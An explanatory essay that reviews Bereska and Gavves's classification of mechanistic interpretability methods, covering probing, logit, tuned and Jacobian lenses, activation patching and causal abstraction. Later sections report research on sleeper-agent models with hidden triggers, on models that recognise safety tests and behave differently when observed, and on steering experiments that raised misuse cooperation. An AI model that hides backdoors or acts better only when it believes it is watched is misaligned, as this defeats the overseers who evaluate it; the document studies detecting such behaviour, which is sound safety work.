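# Leonard Bereska's classification of mechanistic interpretability methods

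## What does the review classify, and by what criteria?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and they cannot find it by reading through the weights. Interpretability research tries to recover all or part of that procedure. Kowalska (2025) distinguishes interpretability, which is about how a system works inside, from the neighbouring field of explainability, which is about why it produced a certain output.

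Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, both then at the University of Amsterdam, published the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. It covers the most ambitious branch of interpretability, whose goal they describe as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode. Most of the accessible introductions at the time were blog posts and reading lists, and Bereska and Gavves wanted to give researchers and practitioners one structured account. Their interest comes from AI safety. A model that deceives its users well behaves just like an honest one, so evidence of the deception would have to come from inside the model.

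Bereska and Gavves arrange interpretability methods in a range from the outside of a model inwards, with mechanistic methods at the inner end. Behavioural methods treat the model as a black box and compare inputs with outputs. Attributional methods use gradients to estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Concept-based methods start from an idea people already have, such as truthfulness, and look for it in the model's internal representations. Mechanistic methods start from the model's components and build up an account of how they cause the output. The border between concept-based and mechanistic methods is the weakest part of this scheme, and probing, one of the most common methods, falls on that border.

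### The things under study

The review mostly covers transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream into a score for each entry in the model's vocabulary. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. They include the values in the residual stream and those computed inside each layer.

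Bereska and Gavves call the coordinate directions of an activation vector neurons. They add that the term is meaningful only where the architecture treats those directions differently from all others, which they call a privileged basis. A layer that applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, so there is no particular reason to expect any one of its coordinates to represent something by itself.

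Even with a privileged basis, a neuron can represent more than one thing. The review gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic and are common in transformers. Bereska and Gavves therefore define features without reference to neurons, as the basic units of a network's representations that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

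To decide whether a feature "cannot be broken down", the review uses a test from Joshua Engels and colleagues. Suppose some transformation splits a candidate feature into two parts, *a* and *b*. The candidate is reducible if the parts vary independently, so that p(a,b) = p(a)p(b), or if their joint distribution is a mixture, p(a,b) = w·p₁(a,b) + (1−w)·p₂(a,b), in which p₁ has fewer dimensions than the whole. For example, a candidate that tracked both the colour and the shape of an object would count as two features if colour and shape varied independently.

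Bereska and Gavves also give an alternative definition from Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which a feature is anything a network would assign its own neuron if the number of neurons were not limited. Neither definition requires that a person could name the feature. This is deliberate, because a definition limited to human concepts would leave out any patterns that networks use but people do not. Invisible changes to an image can fool an image classifier, which suggests that networks do rely on some such patterns.

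The phrase "neurons to spare" points to the superposition hypothesis, according to which networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space of *n* dimensions grows exponentially with *n*, even though only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular. However, features whose directions are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other.

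Nelson Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when this trade-off is worthwhile, and Bereska and Gavves set out its equations. The model multiplies a list of feature values *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get a shorter vector, h = Wx. It then approximates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs, where aᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

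Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose two equally important features, each either 0 or 1, share a single neuron, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. When only the first is active, h is 1, Wᵀh is (1, −1), and ReLU correctly turns this into (1, 0). The second feature alone works the same way with the signs reversed. When both are active, they cancel, h is 0, and the model loses both. If each feature is active on one input in ten, independently of the other, both are active on one input in a hundred, and the average error is 0.02. If the neuron represented only the first feature, the model would miss the second on one input in ten, for an average error of 0.1. Sharing therefore gives one fifth of the error, and in this example it stays better until each feature is active half of the time.

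A neuron may be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, and Bereska and Gavves mention two. A network might have enough dimensions for all its features but still represent them along directions that do not line up with the neurons. Or noise during training, such as dropout (randomly switching neurons off), might have led the network to spread single features redundantly over several neurons.

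The linear representation hypothesis is a separate claim, though the two often appear together. It holds that features are directions in activation space, meaning weighted sums of neurons. Many interpretability methods rely on it, because a direction is easy to look for and easy to add or subtract. Transformer layers consist largely of matrix multiplications, which handle directions readily, so there is some reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved an apparent counterexample, a model that had learned the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues had needed a non-linear classifier to read the board from the model's activations when they described the pieces as black and white, but a linear classifier was enough once the pieces were described as the player's own and the opponent's. Bereska and Gavves do accept as an exception the finding by Engels and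 colleagues that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Interventions confirmed that the models compute with these circles. Bereska and Gavves conclude that linearity is a useful simplification with known limits.

Bereska and Gavves use features to describe what a network represents and circuits to describe what it does with those features. They define a circuit as a sub-graph of the network consisting of features and the weights that connect them. A well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. By 2024 researchers had analysed small networks for tasks such as addition quite thoroughly, but in large models they had done this only for narrow behaviours. It was unsettled whether different models contain the same circuits. The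 evidence in the review favours a weak form of universality, in which models converge on the same principles but implement them differently, over a strong form, in which the same circuits recur.

### Four dimensions

Bereska and Gavves classify mechanistic interpretability methods along four dimensions. They organise their methods chapter by the first, causal nature, which separates observational methods from interventional ones. Observational methods analyse activations or weights without changing them, while interventional methods change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output. The second dimension, phase, is whether a method applies before, during or after training; methods applied after training are called post-hoc. Locality is whether a method explains particular inputs or decisions, or the model's behaviour in general. Comprehensiveness is whether the explanation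 covers only some component or aspect of the model, or is exhaustive.

Locality and comprehensiveness are separate criteria, though they are easy to confuse. An account of everything the model computed in answering one question would be local but comprehensive, while a description of one component that continues repeated patterns in any text would be global but partial.

Activation patching, a central method in the field, illustrates the criteria. A researcher copies an activation from a run on a prompt about the Colosseum into a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the predicted city changes from Paris to Rome. The method is an intervention because it alters the network's internal state, and post-hoc because the model has already been trained. It is local because the finding concerns one pair of prompts, and partial because it identifies a place in the network that matters for the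 answer without explaining how the network computes the answer there.

Activation patching has the same causal nature and phase however it is used, but its locality and comprehensiveness are less firm. If a researcher repeats the experiment over thousands of prompts from a template, the result starts to look global, at least for that template. If the model is tiny and the researcher patches every component, the result may approach a comprehensive account. Bereska and Gavves's own survey of the field supports this doubt, since it associates partial explanations with large models and comprehensive ones with toy models. On that reading, comprehensiveness is a property of a study and only loosely of a method.

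The review's Table 1 has eleven rows and covers all four dimensions. The table below arranges the methods from the review's text differently. It includes only causal nature and phase, which depend on the method alone, and adds what the researcher does.

| Method | What the researcher does | Causal nature | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example-based methods | Finds real inputs that strongly activate a neuron or layer | Observation | Post-hoc |
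| Feature visualisation | Generates artificial inputs that maximise a neuron's activation | Observation | Post-hoc |
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to predict a property from activations | Observation | Post-hoc |
| Structured probes | Searches activations for a direction with a required logical pattern, such as consistency between a statement and its negation | Observation | Post-hoc |
| Logit lens and variants | Turns intermediate activations into scores over the vocabulary | Observation | Post-hoc |
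| Sparse autoencoders | Trains a second network to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary | Observation | Post-hoc |
| Activation patching | Replaces an activation and measures the effect on the output | Intervention | Post-hoc |
| Path patching | Does the same for particular connections between components | Intervention | Post-hoc |
| Causal abstraction | Tests whether a simpler causal model matches the network under intervention | Intervention | Post-hoc |
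| Hypothesis testing | Checks a proposed explanation by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if it is true | Intervention | Post-hoc |
| Intrinsic methods | Designs or trains the network so that it is easier to interpret | Does not readily apply | Before or during training |

Bereska and Gavves classify causal abstraction, hypothesis testing and intrinsic methods as global and comprehensive. These labels are best read as describing the methods' aims, since a hypothesis about one narrow behaviour can pass a rigorous test and still leave most of the model unexplained.

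Ten of the eleven rows above are post-hoc, so phase barely distinguishes the methods. The main difference is whether they observe or intervene, and this is the only criterion that helps a reader judge what kind of conclusion a result can support. For example, a probe may show that an activation contains information about the grammatical number of a noun, even if the model doesn't use that information. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

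### What falls between the rows

Bereska and Gavves discuss two lines of work that have no row in their table. One is circuit discovery, the automated search for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, which they cover in a later passage on scaling. Its omission is defensible, because the algorithms consist largely of repeated patching or masking and could be classed under activation patching. But they identify a whole sub-graph rather than assess one component, and they can fail in ways that activation patching does not.

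The table also leaves out steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to a model's activations to strengthen or suppress a concept such as honesty. Steering is clearly an intervention by the causal criterion. Bereska and Gavves treat it mainly as a concept-based technique, under the name representation engineering, and say that these interventions do not operate through specific mechanisms. That is a fair reason to leave it out of a table of mechanistic methods, but the table doesn't apply it consistently, since it includes structured probes, which the review also describes as working from the top down.

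Probing shows the same problem more clearly. The review introduces probing, which involves training classifiers on activations, as an example of concept-based interpretability, an approach it distinguishes from the mechanistic one. Yet it later treats probing as a core mechanistic method. In the accepted text, Bereska and Gavves explain that older work used probes to study high-level concepts such as linguistic structure, whereas mechanistic researchers use them to study underlying computations. They call this difference nuanced rather than clear-cut. On their account, whether a probe is mechanistic depends on the purpose of the person who trains it, which none of the four dimensions covers.

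The review's survey chapter then sorts the field a second time, by stage of training: intrinsic interpretability, which builds transparency in; developmental interpretability, which follows how internal structure forms while the model learns; and post-hoc interpretability, with its automation as a further topic. This covers some work that the table neglects, most clearly developmental work. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, for instance, used a quantity from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn, to find when in training a small transformer picked up two-word patterns, longer patterns, and then a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. Such work belongs to the same phase as intrinsic methods and, like probing, observes the model without intervening, but it would be odd to group it with either.

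The second sorting, into observation and intervention, is also older than the table's scheme, at least within the methods chapter. The July 2024 submission already had a part on each, but only the accepted version of August 2024 puts a four-dimension taxonomy before them. The July survey chapter was organized by stage of training, and its passage on post-hoc work distinguished local from global explanations and partial from comprehensive ones. For the August version, Bereska and Gavves brought these distinctions together and applied them to methods. Locality and comprehensiveness originally described research projects, which may explain why they fit methods loosely.

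### Other ways to divide the field

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Daking Rai and colleagues, also dates from 2024 but organises the subject by research task. It lists techniques under tasks such as studying features, studying circuits or checking whether a finding carries over to other models. This order is probably more convenient for someone starting a project. Circuit discovery also fits into it easily, because it is primarily a task rather than a technique. However, the same method appears in several places, and a probe and a patching experiment can appear under the same task although they provide evidence of different strength. Bereska and Gavves classify the two separately, which makes their arrangement more useful to a reader who has to judge a published claim.

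One could also narrow the field instead of subdividing it, and count an analysis as mechanistic only if it supports causal claims. Under that rule, a probe would qualify only once the researcher had intervened on the direction it found and shown that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. There is a good case for this rule. Bereska and Gavves write that the focus on causal methods distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from older, more observational techniques, yet six of the eleven methods in the table above only observe. The stricter rule would make the name fit the stated aim, and it would make it harder to present a correlation in a model's activations as a discovery about how the model works.

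The argument against a strict boundary that requires causal evidence is that research seldom begins with a causal claim. Researchers have to notice a pattern before they can test it, and they use observational methods to do so. Under a strict boundary, a probe could fall outside the field until an intervention succeeded, then count as part of it without having changed. This would make more sense if "mechanistic" described an analysis and the evidence behind it. But Bereska and Gavves are classifying tools, and using a tool successfully doesn't change its category.

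## What can probes and lenses show about a network they only read?

Probing starts from a property that the researcher can label, such as the grammatical number of nouns. To test whether a model represents this property, the researcher runs sentences with known singular or plural nouns through it and saves the activation *h* at one layer and token position. The researcher then fits a classifier, called a probe, to these activations. It usually has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights and *g* turns the result into probabilities. The model's weights stay fixed. If the probe predicts grammatical number correctly on new sentences, the activations contain information about it. Repeating this at every layer shows where that information is easiest to read.

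Bereska and Gavves warn that a probe's high score may reflect what the probe can learn rather than what the model represents. For instance, if an activation preserves a noun's spelling, a large classifier might work out from the spelling whether the noun is singular or plural. Bereska and Gavves also warn that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

Both problems have partial remedies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a much longer survey of the field, describes a control for the first, devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. They train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a "selectivity" of only five points, so its high score is weak evidence about the model. For the second problem, Yanai Elazar and colleagues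 remove what the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If *w* is the probe's direction, they replace *h* with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which has no component along *w*. This is already an intervention. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have been using the information, because it may have a second copy elsewhere.

### When a linear probe fails

Bereska and Gavves think the linear representation hypothesis largely resolves the concern about overpowered probes. If features are directions, a linear probe should be able to find any feature the model has, and its failure suggests that the feature is absent. If a more complex probe then succeeds, they take this to mean that the model contains information from which a complex function can compute the property, but doesn't represent the property itself. Linear probes would therefore be enough in most cases, and researchers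 wouldn't need to decide how complex a probe may be.

Barez and colleagues take a stricter view and list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot justify. The Othello model helps compare the two positions. A linear probe failed on "black" and "white" where a non-linear one succeeded, so the argument above would have implied that the model had only the information needed to work out the board. But a linear probe succeeded with "mine" and "yours", which showed that the model did represent the board itself.

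The labels mattered so much because a linear probe cannot multiply its inputs. If *c* is +1 for a black piece and −1 for a white one, and *t* is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then the product m = c × t is +1 when the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black piece therefore has m = +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If the model stores *m* as a direction, that direction has roughly no relation to colour over a whole game. To recover colour, a probe would have to compute c = m × t. A non-linear probe can do this, but a linear probe can only add weighted inputs, so it fails even if the activation also contains *t*.

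The review's argument holds in a narrow sense, since the model had no direction for "black". But the model did have a linear representation of the board, even though a researcher would naturally have concluded from the first result that it didn't. A failed linear probe is evidence against only one way of labelling the world, and there is no complete list of the others to try.

A successful linear probe can also mislead. For example, language models arrange the days of the week on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six, so a linear probe for "Tuesday" should work well. A researcher who trained a probe for each day might report seven separate features where the model has a single two-dimensional one.

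### Looking for truth without labels

Ordinary probing also needs someone who knows the right answers, which is a problem for questions that people can't answer themselves. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in a method called contrast-consistent search, the main example of a structured probe in the review. The researcher turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no. A linear probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises

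(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term rules out the trivial solution in which every probability is one half. The formula does not use the correct answers. The hope is that a direction with this logical pattern will be the model's own representation of truth.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected that arbitrary features can satisfy the formula equally well. If some of the questions are about sport, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every sport question, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms are then zero on every pair, although the probe's answers depend only on the topic. Whether a linear probe can do this depends on how the activations are arranged. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues found that methods of this kind often detect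 the most prominent feature in the data, and that the result changes with the wording of the prompt. Bereska and Gavves add that a language model can simulate characters, so the search may find what some character would believe.

The objection seems decisive against treating a low loss as evidence that the probe has found truth. One can still treat the direction as a guess and check it on questions with known answers, but that check again requires labels, which don't exist for the questions that motivated the method.

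### Three lenses

With a lens, the researcher doesn't choose a property in advance. The model's own final step, which produces its vocabulary scores, has two parts: a normalisation rescales the residual stream vector, and then a matrix *U*, the unembedding, gives one score per token. A lens applies this step to an activation from an earlier layer, after passing it through some map *A*:

scores = softmax(U · norm(A(h))),

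where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The three main lenses differ only in the map.

| Lens | A(h) | Origin of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | None needed |
| Tuned lens | Wh + b | Training at each layer to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | Averaging, at each layer, the effects of small changes in *h* on the final layer |

The logit lens, introduced by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist in 2020, leaves the activation unchanged. This has some chance of working because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so early and late vectors have the same number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, may enter the lens's top twenty tokens at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer. But the logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in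 the middle of the network as at the end. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the lens favours certain tokens, becomes unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for the change of direction by training a matrix and a constant vector for each layer, so that the lens's output comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction. But this training rewards anything that helps predict the output, so the lens can use early hints about the answer and skip the steps by which the model reaches it.

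Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how the final layer would change if an activation changed slightly. For small changes the relationship is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, over positions within each prompt, and over effects on the current and all later positions. The average, *J* = E[∂h_final/∂h], replaces the trained map. If later layers generally move a concept from one direction to another before the model can output it, *J* makes the same move. Including later positions matters because a model may represent a concept several words before using it.

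One example is a question whose answer is "red" and which requires the model to identify Mars as an intermediate step. Applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but produces meaningless fragments in the layers below them. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

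Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. They measured how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on two. They also deleted each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the model's activations. On the multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either of the others. At predicting the model's next token, however, the tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network.

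These results support using the lens for its intended purpose. However, its inventors chose the tests and used only single-token intermediates, which favors the lens because it cannot identify anything longer. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens's output is mostly noise.

One independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. The Jacobian lens did worse in all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. The test mainly measured how well each lens recovered the model's next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens does badly on that, so this result hardly counts against them. The lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is a more serious problem because it averages over effects on later positions. But the test did not examine how well the lens finds intermediate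 steps, which is a different task from predicting upcoming text. The logit lens is also unusually good on GPT-2, and GPT-2 medium has only 355 million parameters. Another outside team did reproduce several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a far larger model. It is still unclear whether the lens is useful on small models, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their results depend on size.

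### Is the Jacobian lens observational?

The review classes the logit lens and its variants as observational. Applying a Jacobian lens is purely observational, because it multiplies a saved activation by a matrix without changing the model's run. But the matrix estimates what would happen if someone changed the activation. The tuned lens is not based on such an estimate, because it is trained only on activations and the outputs that occur with them.

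The review discusses attribution patching, which uses derivatives to approximate the results of many patching experiments, among the interventional methods. By that precedent, building a Jacobian lens is interventional, though one could object that fitting the lens only involves calculating derivatives and doesn't change anything. Using the finished lens is observational. The review's first dimension gives each method a single causal nature, so it has no place for a method that combines the two.

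Since *J* is an average over other prompts, a high score for "Mars" means that such an activation generally pushes the model towards saying "Mars", now or later. It doesn't establish that the model used the concept on this prompt. To show that, Gurnee and colleagues had to intervene. They asked the model to think of a sport, found "soccer" with the lens, and swapped the lens's direction for soccer with its direction for rugby. The model then answered "rugby". Across fourteen categories, such as countries and animals, these swaps brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

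### Reading a model for signs that it recognises a test

A correlation may be enough for some safety purposes, since a monitor that reliably raises an alarm is useful even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested such a monitor on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, sets off harmful behaviour. They took the average activation for "yes" answers to questions like whether the model was doing something dangerous, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and used the difference as a probe. Barez and colleagues report that the probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one, so 50% is chance. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input lay so far apart in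 activation space that many directions would have separated them. Behaviour that nobody trained in on purpose may be harder to detect this way.

Evaluation awareness is a case of this harder kind. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and might not mention the test. Anthropic describes a probe for this recognition in the system card it released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The probe's direction is the difference in average activation between prompts that present a situation as a test and prompts that describe the same situation without calling it a test.

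Anthropic calls the probe somewhat noisy, and it correlated only weakly with a second tool, an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. The main figures in the system card come from the verbaliser and a grading of the model's visible text. In automated behavioural tests, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of evaluation awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed it, mostly without the model saying so. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal coding work, the verbaliser found signs of evaluation awareness in only seven. Anthropic used the probe as a cross-check and had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged.

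When the tools disagreed, it is hard to tell which was wrong, because there was no independent record of what the model represented. The verbaliser is not a safe standard either, since Barez and colleagues warn that such systems can reconstruct the original input from the activation and guess an explanation from that. It might then output "safety test" because the scenario would look like one to any reader.

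Anthropic also suppressed representations of this kind in an earlier version of the model. The team used paired prompts to build three directions, one each for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each direction in turn from the model's activations. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Cooperation with human misuse increased most, while effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Random directions had smaller or non-significant effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Even then, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of the unmodified Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

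This experiment is better evidence than a probe score that the model uses something along these directions, but it is less certain what the model uses. A direction that separates tests from ordinary situations could also represent general suspicion of the user, and a less suspicious model would presumably cooperate more with misuse whether or not it recognised a test. The experiment also does not validate the noisy probe, which Anthropic built from a different set of prompts.

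Lenses have a similar problem. They need no training labels, but someone still has to decide which output words count as signs of evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test of whether the Jacobian lens could predict when a model built for such experiments would emit a certain marker. With Anthropic's way of reading the lens, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance. With a longer word list, the median was 0.717, and scores ranged from 0.516 to 0.821 across benchmarks. The lens was the same both times, so the difference came from how the researchers turned its word scores into a prediction.

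## What do activation patching and other interventions add?

A probe can show that an activation and an output vary together, but the input may cause both. For example, the word "Colosseum" could cause the activation and, by a separate route, lead the model to answer "Rome". To rule this out, a researcher changes the activation and leaves the input alone, so any change in the answer must come from the activation. Such experiments are hard in most sciences, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that a researcher studying a neural network knows every parameter, can read every internal value, and can intervene as often as necessary.

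### The patching protocol

Bereska and Gavves describe activation patching in four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean input, "Colosseum in Rome", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input, "Eiffel Tower in Paris".
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with the saved one. In the review's example this is the activation of an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately.
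4. Compare the outputs to see whether the prediction has moved from Paris to Rome.

The two inputs should differ only in what the researcher wants to study. A component that only detects that a city name comes next will have about the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little. Patching therefore highlights the components that handle the difference between the landmarks.

Ablation instead removes a component's contribution altogether. Researchers replace the component's activation with zeros, its average, random noise, or its activation on some other input. Bereska and Gavves favour the last option, resampling, because it disturbs the usual distribution of activations least. For example, if a component always outputs either +1 or −1, resampling gives later layers one of those values, while averaging can give them 0, which they never receive from it in normal use. If the model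 fails after averaging, the failure may only show that it handles unfamiliar values badly.

Resampling also has drawbacks. Results depend on which input supplies the replacement, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts. The new value may also fit badly with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem and, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), found that unnatural activations are common across several kinds of intervention, though some are harmless.

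### Two directions, two kinds of evidence

The protocol above patches a clean activation into a corrupted run. A researcher can also patch a corrupted activation into a clean run to answer a different question. For example, a component might compute OR or AND from two earlier values that are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run.

| Run | Values | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|
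| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with one clean value patched in | 1, 0 | 1 (restored) | 0 (no change) |
| Clean, with one corrupted value patched in | 0, 1 | 1 (no change) | 0 (broken) |

Patching clean activations into the corrupted run finds values that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, such as either input to the OR gate. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds values that are necessary for it, such as either input to the AND gate. The review's main text gives the same account, but the caption of Figure 9b, which shows the two gates, reverses the directions. The recommendation there is to find the inputs of an OR gate by patching corrupted activations into the clean run. This would miss both inputs, as the last row of the table shows.

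A patch that has no effect is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, at least until the researcher has also patched in the other direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for more than one kind of experiment before anyone claims to have found a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

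### Patching a connection or a direction

Ordinary patching measures a component's effect through everything that comes after it, while path patching measures its effect through particular connections. In the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John, Kevin Wang and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, which move information between token positions. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name to the output. A researcher can test this link by changing what the first group sends to the second while every other component receives the original signal. If the answer changes about as much as it does under ordinary patching of the first group, most of the effect passes through that link.

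Subspace patching is narrower in a different way. If features are directions, replacing a whole activation changes many features at once. The researcher can instead replace only the part along one direction *v* of length one:

h_patched = h + (h′·v − h·v)v,

where *h* is the activation in the current run and *h′* the activation in the other run. Everything perpendicular to *v* stays as it was.

This requires knowing *v*. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds *v* by training while keeping the model's weights fixed. For the names task, the training data include pairs of sentences in which the two names appear in opposite orders. DAS adjusts *v* until patching along it makes the model answer as though the names had swapped places. When the order is the same in both sentences, the patch should not change the answer.

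### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network behaves like a proposed algorithm under intervention, which goes beyond locating an important activation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small network that receives four bits and has to determine whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". The proposed algorithm computes the two answers, *B₁* and *B₂*, and then compares them.

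Two units in the network compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero exactly when the first two bits are equal, so the researcher maps this pair of units to *B₁*. On the input 0, 0, 1, 1, both comparisons are true and the final answer is yes. The researcher then gives the two units the values they have on an input beginning 1, 0. In the algorithm, this makes *B₁* false and changes the final answer to no. The network has to change its answer too. Geiger and colleagues write the general requirement as

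τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* the algorithm, *i* an intervention on the network, and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. Real networks rarely satisfy this condition completely, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

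Bereska and Gavves rank three tests by strictness:

- Full causal abstraction is the strictest, since the effects of an intervention have to match all the way through.
- Locally consistent abstractions only have to match one step beyond the intervention.
- Causal scrubbing is the most permissive. The researcher specifies the network's graph, a simpler explanatory graph, and a map from the nodes of the second to the first. The test then swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right, and measures how well the network still performs.

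In the four-bit network, scrubbing could replace the two units' values on an input beginning 0, 0 with their values on an input beginning 1, 1, because the first two bits are equal in both inputs. A stricter test rejects more bad explanations, but it may reject every explanation of a large network.

### Self-repair and other limits

Researchers have to construct input pairs by hand, which favours behaviours that fit a sentence template, and then inspect the results to find the important part of the network. Automated circuit discovery reduces this work. Bereska and Gavves also warn of second-order effects. In the AND gate, for example, corrupting either input lowers the output by 1, and corrupting both also lowers it by 1, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that such interactions grow with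 the distance between the clean and patched activations.

A further limit is self-repair, also called the hydra effect, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablated component. McGrath and colleagues measured it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next token with the drop in that score after they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

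Two changes in later layers explained the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer there directly contributed 1 point, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.3 points. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would badly underestimate the layer's role in the intact model.

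Wang and colleagues had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout had caused them, because randomly disabling neurons during training could encourage a network to develop spares. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues don't know why it repairs damage that never occurs in normal use.

### Can a patch work for the wrong reason?

DAS selects a direction because patching along it has the desired effect. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a direction may have nothing to do with how the model normally works. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number *x* into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals *x*. Only *h₃* carries the input to the output. *h₁* has no effect on the output, and *h₂* could affect it but is always zero.

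Patching a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between *h₁* and *h₂*, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching *h₃* instead would give the same output. The first patch took the difference between the runs in *h₁*, which does not affect the output, and put part of it into *h₂*, which is normally zero.

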